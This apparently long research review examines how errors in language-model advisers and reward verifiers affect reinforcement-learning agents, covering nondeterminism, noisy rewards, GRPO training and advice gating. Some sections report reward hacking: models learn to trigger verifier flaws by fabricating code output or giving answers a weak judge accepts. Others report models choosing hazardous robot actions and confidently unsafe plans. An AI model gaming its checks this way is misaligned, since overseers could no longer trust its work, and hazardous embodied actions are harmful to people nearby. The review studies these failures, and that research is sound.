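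### Why answers change at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random, but the scores can change slightly from run to run. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

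A computer that repeats the same additions in the same order rounds the same way and gets the same result. But a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) identifies another cause, which applies even when the server handles one request at a time. Servers save time by reusing stored calculations for text they have already processed, and this can also change the rounding.

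These differences are tiny, so they change the chosen token only when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. On the ledge, they would not affect an adviser that scores "along" higher than "outward" by 2. But in a longer answer, one changed token can alter everything that follows. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the Thinking Machines work, researchers sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

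This may be partly why short answers are more stable. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, 2–7% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 18–21% when it reasoned first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also found that models with shorter answers were less affected, because fewer tokens could change. But Yorke's shorter prompts also dropped some other instructions, and the judge declared far more ties, so length probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

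Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the speed of a batch of 11 by 56%. Reproducible advice isn't necessarily better. If "along" and "outward" are nearly tied and the model always picks "outward" when it is wrong, it will make that error every time instead of occasionally.

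### Changing the wording

An adviser in a real system rarely sees the same prompt twice, because the description of the situation changes as the agent moves. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of repetition and wording separately in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. They had three models score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, at temperature zero. Each model scored every plan five times in its original form, and then 55 versions that presented the same plan differently, for instance by discussing the travellers in another order.

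Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score every time a prompt was repeated, but its variance reached 1.72 when the prompt was reworded. A test that only repeated the prompt would have missed this variation. DeepSeek V4 Flash varied on both measures, and in a few groups of plans its scores varied more between identical repeats than between rewordings. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the average variance across Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus was 0.42 for repeats and 1.10 for rewordings.

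Yagubyan's judges were sensitive to wording too. Two instructions with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 answers.

Sensitivity to wording can act like systematic or random error. If the designers describe a state in the same words every time, an unlucky phrase can produce the same wrong advice on every visit. If the description keeps changing, the advice may look random. Averaging over several wordings might help in both cases, but averaging repeated answers to one prompt would not.

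### Wrong every time

The most recent large test of consistency suggests that the best models' remaining errors are mostly persistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. They put each question to 18 models six times, at the providers' default settings. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their average score was 86% when scoring required four correct answers to each of the four variants, or 16 in all.

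Scores for repeated tries at the same question show that the drop from 97% to 86% is not the result of random slips. They give the chance that a model is right on all four tries and the chance that it is right on at least one. Subtracting the second from 100% gives the chance that it is wrong every time.

| Model | Right on all four tries | Mixed | Wrong on all four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
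| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong on 2.2% of single tries, and nearly all of those errors are on questions it gets wrong every time, so a majority vote over repeated answers would hardly help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is wrong on 31% of single tries, but only about half of those errors are on questions it always gets wrong, so a majority vote would help it more. A designer who replaces a weak adviser with a strong one may therefore get far fewer errors, but a larger share of them will recur when the question is repeated.

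Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so these error rates are not typical of ordinary questions. The kinds of error are still relevant to vision-language advisers. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and the most common mistake was misjudging a position, direction or path. Many errors were also specific to one question. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models made only 11 errors in total on the other three.

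### Confident and dangerous plans

A persistent error would be easier to handle if the model reported low confidence in it. In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to plan household tasks and state their confidence in each step. Human reviewers judged 12–29% of the plans unsafe, for example because they left a stove on. The average stated confidence in the unsafe plans was 86–91%. Explicit safety instructions reduced the number of unsafe plans, but average confidence in the remaining ones was still about 90%.

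This shows that high stated confidence does not guarantee a safe plan. Confidence could still be useful as a warning, because safe plans might have scored even higher, but the researchers give no figure for them. They also averaged confidence over all the steps of a plan, which could hide one doubtful step among many routine ones. Both models are now old, and a model might not repeat an answer it gave confidently.

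Newer benchmarks test stronger models but measure danger rather than stated confidence. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 robot-planning tasks. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table completes the task, but putting it in a closed drawer also keeps the child safe. A program checked every plan against fixed rules, so the verdicts did not depend on another language model.

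Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 did best on safety, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Among 18 open models, the rate of producing workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose strongly with model size. The share of plans that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%.

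These figures do not show whether a model would make the same dangerous plan again. However, across seven models, dangerous plans were more common on tasks where the safe plan needed extra steps, a pattern that sampling noise alone would not produce.

Models can also behave differently when they act than when they answer questions. *SayDo* (2026) tested six current models on eleven hazardous tasks. The models chose the hazardous action 14% of the time when asked what an imagined robot should do, but carried it out 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The three open models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no clear trend, and the GPT models never exceeded 10%.

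A model's error rate in conversation can therefore be far lower than its error rate when it controls a robot. Because the model chose the hazardous action 90% of the time, a majority vote would make that action even more likely. Qwen3.8-27B is also the model that moved the saltshaker for Ma and colleagues. It completed 81% of their household tasks, but their test checked only whether it reached the goal, not whether it did anything dangerous on the way.

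## Experiments that add controlled errors to the reward

Researchers test how an adviser's errors affect an agent that learns from its advice by starting with a reward or teacher that is always right, corrupting a known share of its signals, and comparing the results with training on clean signals. This way they know the rate and type of the errors, which they rarely would with a real adviser.

Most of these experiments measure task performance, often in programming or arithmetic, where no state is unsafe. They also add errors to the reward, not to the separate cost signal that counts harm, so they are much better evidence about how errors affect learning than about how they affect safety.

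A reward can be wrongly given (a *false positive*) or wrongly withheld (a *false negative*). The false positive rate, FP, is the share of undeserving actions that receive a reward, and the false negative rate, FN, is the share of deserving actions that do not.

### Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

If the designers know both rates, they can make the average reward right again. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, do this by replacing each observed reward with a different number. Suppose the true reward is always 1 or 0, with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives. Let the agent receive a whenever it observes a 1, and b whenever it observes a 0. The averages are right if

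0.9a + 0.1b = 1 (when the true reward is 1)

0.2a + 0.8b = 0 (when the true reward is 0)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.7(a − b) = 1, and the solution is a = 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 and b = −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. In general,

a = (1 − FP) / (1 − FP − FN) and b = −FP / (1 − FP − FN)

An action whose true reward is 1 now receives 1.14 in 90% of cases and −0.29 in the other 10%, which averages 1. An action whose true reward is 0 receives 1.14 in 20% of cases and −0.29 in the other 80%, which averages 0.

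Individual rewards are still noisy. The two possible values are 1.43 apart, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.43² ≈ 0.18 for a deserving action and 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.43² ≈ 0.33 for an undeserving one. Without the correction, the variances would be 0.09 and 0.16. The correction fixes the average but doubles the variance, so the agent needs more experience to average out the noise.

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the best policy if the number of states is finite. Their upper limit on the experience needed grows with 1/(1 − FP − FN)², which is about 2 in this example and 100 if both rates are 45%. If the two rates add up to 100%, the observed reward contains no information about the true reward and the correction is undefined.

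The researchers tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each step earns +1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts or the cart moves too far, or after 200 steps. The researchers changed some of the rewards to −1. With 70% of rewards changed (a noise rate of 0.7), a step earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the agent loses least by failing as early as possible. A variant of DQN lasted 12 steps on average with these rewards and 195 with corrected ones.

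If a fallen pole counts as an unsafe state, this is one of the few such experiments in which the score also reflects harm. It is also evidence against the idea that variance is the main danger. The corrected rewards had about 11 times the variance of the uncorrected ones, yet the agent lasted 16 times as long because the average reward was now higher for staying upright. When Wang and colleagues only averaged the noisy rewards to reduce their variance, the agents generally did not reach the best policy.

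### When the error rates are unknown

Designers usually have to estimate the error rates. Wang and colleagues record the rewards for each action in each state over many visits, treat the most common reward as the true one, and count how often the others appear. Using these estimates raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 81% at an error rate of 30%. The gains were uneven, and the score on Seaquest fell by more than a third.

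The method estimates the true reward by majority vote, so it fails when the same wrong reward recurs on every visit.

A later method, from *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025), uses a neural network to predict how likely each level of reward is in a given situation. The network can learn from similar situations as well as repeated visits, and researchers don't have to specify what the errors look like. The method had the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. But it also treats the most likely reward as the true one, so a persistent error would still distort its estimates.

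### Errors that change which policy looks best

The corrected reward is just the observed reward minus FP, divided by 1 − FP − FN. If the errors are equally common in every state, the average observed reward is

FP + J × (true reward), where J = (1 − FN) − FP

J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which statisticians call *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that rewards good and bad actions equally often, and negative for a judge that rewards bad actions more often than good ones.

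Suppose one policy makes real progress on 80 of 100 steps and another on 60. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7 and the policies earn average rewards of 76 and 62. The gap shrinks from 20 to 14, but the better policy still earns more, as it would for any J above zero.

This assumes that both policies collect the same number of rewards. In CartPole they did not, because failing early also ended the penalties. On the ledge, uniform errors could favour a robot that does nothing. At these error rates, a full 20-step crossing earns 18 on average, while standing still for 100 steps would earn 20 from false positives. The correction would fix this, because standing still would then earn zero on average.

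Errors concentrated in certain states are harder to deal with. Suppose a judge rewards the robot for all real progress, but also whenever it leans over the edge. The better policy never leans and earns 80. The other leans on all 40 of its unproductive steps and earns 100, so training would favour the more dangerous policy. Across both policies, the judge rewards every productive step and 40 of the 60 unproductive ones, so J is still positive, at 0.33. Correcting the rewards with these overall rates would not help, because it would shift and rescale both totals in the same way.

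### Training language models with random errors

In most recent experiments on reward errors, the agent is a language model and its action is an answer to a problem. A *verifier*, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code, provides the reward. The usual training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

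In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive what random errors do to this process. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference is J. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every other factor is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. When J is positive, the errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final result. For example, with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a model that is right half the time learns at about 70% of its normal speed.

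Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives the averages over five seeds after training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
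| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the theory. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind, so the results don't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula can explain this if all the problems are about equally hard. At the start, when the model gets 87% of them wrong, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. False positives can reward many of the wrong answers, while false negatives affect only the few right ones.

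### Whole groups and single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and flipped every test result for some groups of 16 answers. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the model's score late in training was within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with clean rewards. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. At 40%, the model's best score was 8 points below its best score with clean rewards, and at 50% it was 30 points below.

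These results are not very precise. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better, and there were only 90 validation problems.

Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses the update for that group, but at 20% noise there are four correct updates for each reversed one. If all 16 answers are equally good, flipping them all leaves them tied, so the model learns nothing from that group. But if only one flips, that answer scores nearly four standard deviations below the average, and GRPO strongly discourages it.

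At a noise rate of 10%, the final score was 88.3 when Plesner and colleagues flipped whole groups and 85.2 when they flipped individual test results, compared with 88.4 for clean training. The 85.2 score comes from only two seeds, but the difference suggests that the damage from a given error rate can depend on which errors occur together.

They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1, compared with 90.0 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 and then declined, even as the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each judge was used in only one training run, but the second result looks more like a model learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts than like random noise.

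### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models to add decimal numbers, using verifiers with deliberate flaws. In some runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, even if the sum was wrong.

With the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" it learned to write code and make up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

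The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A model that rarely writes "python" receives few false positives at first, but each false positive makes the word more likely, so the error rate rises as the model learns. Egashira and colleagues also found a case where a verifier with fewer errors did more damage. Training could collapse when the errors were asymmetric around the correct answer, but progress only leveled off when they were symmetric, even at a strictly higher error rate.

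An agent that learns from a vision-language model's scores could have the same problem if the model accepts scenes that only resemble success. If those scenes are also dangerous, like the robot leaning over the edge, training would lead the agent towards them.

Some systematic errors are less harmful. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model switched to another format and ended up about as accurate as with clean rewards. It could avoid these false negatives without getting worse at the task, but it could collect the "python" false positives only by getting worse.

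### Why the studies disagree

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to directly contradict Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. When every key was wrong, accuracy was 8–10% lower than with correct keys, and no better than when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

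Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so the errors partly cancelled out. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang built their keys from wrong answers by the same kind of model, so the model could earn rewards by repeating errors it was already likely to make.

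The studies also differ in the amount of error they add. When 10% of the answer keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5%, much closer to the results with random flips. Some earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong keys also relied on faulty data. Zhu and Kang checked one such dataset and removed 16.4% of its "wrong" answers, mostly because they were correct.

They also tested a method that, like Wang and colleagues' correction, adjusts rewards for known error rates. With half the keys wrong, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO, because an average error rate doesn't show which keys are wrong. Fixing the data worked better. They corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples in a dataset of database questions, and models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

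Even random errors have different effects in different studies. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed time and penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the final accuracy depends on J, so noise can affect the outcome of training as well as its speed.

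In another study in the review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so researchers may be overestimating how well other models tolerate noise.

It is still unclear whether false positives are generally worse than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to avoid false positives first, but according to the current version of that paper, its experiment cannot settle the question. Each type of error was applied to whole groups, so swapping the two error rates leaves the learning signal essentially unchanged. The best evidence that false positives are harmful concerns those an agent can learn to trigger.

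### Simulated teachers that sometimes give wrong advice

Before language models could advise agents, researchers ran similar experiments with simulated teachers. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) simulated a robot that had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. The teacher was another agent that had already learned the task. The researchers varied how often the teacher gave advice, how often the advice was right (its "consistency") and how often the learner followed it. They used 100 learners in each setting.

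When the teacher advised the learner a quarter of the time, perfect advice helped a great deal, even if the learner followed only a quarter of it. At a consistency of 75%, learners did not do significantly better than those with no teacher, and at 80% their results were still similar. At 95%, learners did almost as well as with perfect advice.

Small differences in consistency matter because mistakes add up over a task, as they do on the ledge. In a 20-step task, a learner that takes advice on a quarter of its steps has about a 72% chance of following wrong advice at least once if the advice is 75% consistent, compared with 22% if it is 95% consistent.

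At 75% consistency, rewards tended to fall slightly as the teacher gave more advice. At lower consistency, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than those that followed all of it. This matches the ledge calculation, where a smaller advice weight limited the damage from a bad adviser.

The agent with the highest reward taught less well than an agent with lower rewards but broader experience. It had specialised in the shortest way of doing the task and had never visited some of the other states, so it had no useful advice for those states. A teacher's own success rate can therefore overstate the quality of its advice.

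Cruz and colleagues report that wrong advice often led to "failed states", from which the robot could not continue, for example when it tried to pick up the cup while holding the sponge. A failure only made the simulated robot start again. The paper gives average rewards and not the number of failures, but large drops in reward probably came mostly from failures. Finishing the task earned 1, failing earned −1, and every other step earned −0.01, so failing instead of finishing lowered the total reward as much as 200 extra steps would.

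## Trials in which language models suggest actions

Cruz and colleagues could set the error rates of their simulated teachers, but a real language model's error rate is unknown in advance and varies from state to state. Most systems in which a language model suggests actions therefore use *gating*, a rule that determines when the agent consults the model or how closely it follows the advice.

According to the mixed-hazard formula, a good gate would raise the advice weight where the adviser's hazard is lower than the agent's and lower it elsewhere. Neither hazard can be observed while the agent is acting, so designers instead use the adviser's confidence, the agent's uncertainty, or an estimate of how useful the answer would be.

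### Weighting advice by the adviser's confidence

*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) uses the adviser's confidence. The agent moves around a small grid and must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, in that order. The adviser is BERT, a small and fairly old language model. After training on 21,500 situations labelled with the correct action, it chose correctly 90% of the time.

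To measure the adviser's confidence, they used *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout is normally a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. The system runs the same prompt through the network several times, with different units switched off each time, and averages the resulting action probabilities. It then calculates the entropy of that average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the n possible actions:

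H = −Σ p log p / log n

H ranges from 0, when the language model puts all its probability on one action, to 1, when it rates every action equally likely. Dropout changes these probabilities, so it can reveal when an answer depends on only a few of the model's units. Asking the same question repeatedly without dropout only draws new answers from the same probabilities.

The system then blends the adviser's probabilities with the agent's:

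P = (1 − H) · P_adviser + H · P_agent

This is the mixture from the ledge calculations, with an advice weight of 1 − H that changes from state to state.

Suppose four passes give the action "outward" probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10% and 95%. Each pass is fairly sure of its answer, but the last one disagrees with the others. The average is 30%, which gives H = 0.88 and an advice weight of only 0.12. If the trained agent's own hazard is 0.02, the blended hazard is

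0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

The disagreement has kept most of the bad advice out. Now suppose all four passes put 98% on "outward". H drops to 0.14, the advice weight rises to 0.86, and the blended hazard is

0.86 × 0.98 + 0.14 × 0.02 ≈ 0.84

The formula gives the adviser nearly full control because the adviser is confident, even though it is wrong. The formula also doesn't account for the agent's ability, so the trained agent, which almost never steps off the ledge on its own, gets the same small share of the decision as a beginner.

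Shoaeinaeini and Harrison measured the adviser's entropy when its advice was wrong. It was above 50% in 80% of cases with dropout and 76% without, so even with dropout, one wrong answer in five received more than half the weight. In one example without dropout, the adviser recommended walking into a wall, and its entropy was 23%, which would give that advice a weight of 0.77.

Guidance clearly increased the agent's reward. Over 3,040 episodes, the guided agent earned a total of 4,319 with dropout and 4,240 without it, while the unguided agent earned 938. Dropout added less than 2%, and every run used the same seed, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

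A version that steadily reduced the adviser's weight from 1 to 0 over the run reached only 2,978. This schedule removed the adviser even though the agent learned little without help.

### A near-perfect adviser

*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula in a system called ULPS. After training on shortest paths calculated by A*, a standard route-planning algorithm, the system's BERT model matched the planner's choice 99.17% of the time. ULPS makes eight dropout passes for every action.

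On a 4-by-4 grid, the agent reached the goal in 99.9% of 1,000 episodes with dropout and 94.0% without it. The average route to the goal took 7.2 steps with dropout and 18.4 without. On an 8-by-8 grid, the success rate was 99.7% with dropout and 72.3% without. An agent with no adviser succeeded 5.9% of the time on the small grid and never on the large one.

These figures cover all of training. The agent failed in only one of the 1,000 small-grid episodes, and its first update came after episode 50, so it succeeded at least 49 times before it had learned anything. This means the adviser was already solving the task. The success rates measure the agent and adviser together, so they don't show how well the agent would do alone after training.

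The gap between the two guided versions is also hard to explain. Bhatta and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overconfidence in the adviser without dropout. But an adviser that is right 99% of the time would complete a seven-step route without a mistake more than 90% of the time, so giving it too much weight should have done little damage. The agent's own poor actions may have caused more of the delay.

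All of the runs used one seed. Bhatta and colleagues also tried nine combinations of dropout rate and number of passes. Eight finished in about 7 steps, and the ninth, with the lowest dropout rate and only four passes, averaged 50 steps, the time limit. One seed is not enough to tell whether those settings are bad or the run was unlucky.

An adviser trained on a planner's answers is also unrepresentative of language models in general. Kadkol and Wong wrote three advice programs by hand for a version of the same task, to match the range of quality they had seen in programs written by language models. Agents that started with the two better programs earned returns of 0.3–0.4 early on and kept improving. Agents that started with the worst program earned almost nothing for the first 500,000 steps and then levelled off near 0.1. On two simpler tasks, agents earned similar returns with all three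 programs within a million steps, so bad advice only slowed learning there.

The language models' own programs often failed by alternating between the same few actions or by walking in a circle. Both errors persist, but in this task they waste time without endangering the agent.

### Asking when the agent is unsure

A gate can measure the agent's uncertainty instead. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate with agents that have already finished training. Its system, Adaptive Safety through Knowledge (ASK), estimates uncertainty by applying Monte Carlo dropout to the agent's network, with 100 passes per step. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the system asks a language model for an action and carries it out, so the advice weight is always either 0 or 1.

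The test used Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, with the slippery setting turned off. The advisers were Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt listed what was on each neighbouring square and on the squares two steps away, so an adviser could avoid the holes if it read the list correctly. The prompt also included the agent's intended action as an "autopilot" suggestion.

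On new 8-by-8 maps, a size familiar to the agent, the agent alone earned an average reward of 0.79 over 100 episodes, and no adviser improved on that. Most advisers hardly ever changed the agent's action. The 3-billion-parameter model changed it in 6.6% of consultations, the highest rate on these maps, and the average reward fell to 0.71.

The results were very different when agents trained on 8-by-8 maps had to cross smaller ones. On 4-by-4 maps, the agent earned no reward alone but 0.95 with either the 32- or the 72-billion-parameter model. On 7-by-7 maps, it earned 0.58 with the smaller of these models and 0.68 with the larger. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters helped very little on maps of any size.

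The agent was so uncertain on unfamiliar maps that it consulted the adviser on 100% of steps. The gate therefore filtered out no requests in these runs, though Monteiro and colleagues present the result as a success for selective advice. The result shows that a large enough language model can cross a small map when its prompt describes the nearby squares. It provides little evidence about whether the agent's uncertainty is a good signal for when to ask.

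It is also unclear how the two components worked together. Language models acting alone scored close to zero in the same study, though on larger maps. Including the agent's suggestion in the prompt may have helped, even though the large models rejected it about half the time.

### What the reward hides about falls

Frozen Lake gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, so an average reward of 0.95 means at most 5% of episodes ended in a hole. An average of 0 could mean that the agent always fell, or that it wandered safely until time ran out.

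Monteiro and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of episode length, but not the number of falls. These figures allow an estimate of the falls, because falls tend to end an episode early and time-outs end it at the 100-step limit. With the agent alone on 4-by-4 maps, episodes lasted 47 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 49. No episode reached the goal, so about 46% must have run to the limit, while the rest ended in a hole almost at once.

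The table shows the same reasoning applied to three of the advisers. Every episode with the 7-billion-parameter model lasted 61 steps, which was apparently the time limit for the advised runs on these maps.

| Who chose the action | Reached the goal | Fell into a hole (estimate) | Ran out of time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| Qwen 7B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
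| Qwen 32B | 95% | 2% | 3% |

Advice from the smallest model in the table raised the agent's reward from 0 to 0.37 but also made falls more common. Reward and falls also increased on every other map size. On 7-by-7 maps, the agent reached the goal in 10% of episodes with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while falls rose from about 72% to about 89%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent earned no more reward than it did alone, but it apparently never fell.

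The agent earns more reward with suggestions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model than with those from the other model, but it also falls much more often. In this environment, reward is a good guide to safety only when it is close to 1, because a reward that high is possible only with few falls.

The drop from 0.79 to 0.71 on the familiar 8-by-8 maps looks less worrying in terms of falls, which rose only from 21% to about 23%. The other extra failures were time-outs.

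### Better prompts and steadier training

An uncertainty gate can also fail because the adviser has nothing to add. A follow-up paper, *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that could see only part of their surroundings. With the original kind of prompt, the adviser changed the agent's action on at most 1% of steps. The researchers then added a map of the area seen so far and a record of earlier moves.

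In FourRooms, a maze-like task, the success rate over 100 test episodes rose from 53% for the agent alone to 70%. The better prompt led to a different action on only about 2% of steps. A slightly larger Qwen model reached 69% when it made every decision itself, so much of the gate's benefit was in reducing calls to the model. The maze contains no dangers, so the extra successes do not show greater safety.

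In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini consulted an adviser during training, which tests more directly whether advice makes learning more erratic. They trained PPO agents on a single 8-by-8 Frozen Lake map, again without slipping. When an agent's action probabilities were spread too evenly, a second random draw decided whether the agent would follow the suggestion of Gemma3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters.

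Gemma3 never solved the map when it acted alone, but all five guided runs learned to reach the goal almost every time. Without guidance, some runs learned quickly and others earned almost no reward throughout. Guidance from an unreliable model therefore made results vary much less across seeds, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

A likely reason is that the advice replaced choices that were already close to random. The agent only needs to reach the goal a few times to start learning from the reward, and a flawed adviser can make those first successes more likely. The agent can then learn to avoid suggestions that turn out badly. However, five seeds and one map are a small basis for a general conclusion.

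The system also stored each answer and reused it when the agent returned to the same situation. This saves time, but it turns sampling noise into persistent error, because one bad answer is repeated on every later visit. The random draw reduces the effect by sometimes letting the agent choose for itself. Merler and colleagues report rewards but not falls, so it is unclear whether the steadier training also involved fewer falls.

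### Asking when the answer is worth the price

An agent can be uncertain without needing advice, for example when it is choosing between two equally good routes. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) therefore try to estimate how much advice would help before the agent asks for it.

Their system predicts how likely the adviser is to give each possible answer, based on its earlier answers. For each one, it works out what the agent would do next and how much return would follow. It then subtracts the return the agent expects without advice. The difference, averaged over the possible answers, is the estimated value of asking, Δ. The system asks only if

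Δ − β ≥ c

where β is a safety margin for errors in the estimate and c is the price of a call.

Suppose the agent is about to explore with an action that has an estimated return of 0.40. The adviser has a 60% chance of suggesting an action worth 0.50 and a 40% chance of suggesting a worse one, which the system would reject. The value of asking is therefore 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.06. With a margin of 0.002 and a query penalty of 0.005, the system asks. If the agent were about to take the 0.50 action, the value of asking would be zero and the system would not ask.

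Shihab and colleagues tested the method on GoToObj and GoToLocal, two tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. In both tasks, the agent must walk to a named object. The advisers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each method ran for 60 episodes on each of 20 seeds. The table gives the results for the smaller adviser, with calls added up over the 60 episodes.

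| When the agent asks | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When it is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the estimated value is high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks. The adviser's mistakes kept overriding an improving agent, and the larger model did no better. On GoToObj, selective asking beat never asking by 0.029 (95% confidence interval ±0.016) and used about 98% fewer calls than always asking. The gain with the larger adviser was 0.030.

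The advice did not improve returns on GoToLocal (a difference of −0.007 ± 0.023). The system still made 59 calls, so it did not detect that the advice was useless. Across both tasks, the average gain was 0.011 ± 0.015, so the true gain could be zero. Even the best return was low, since a quick success in these tasks earns close to 1.

### Does it matter when the agent asks?

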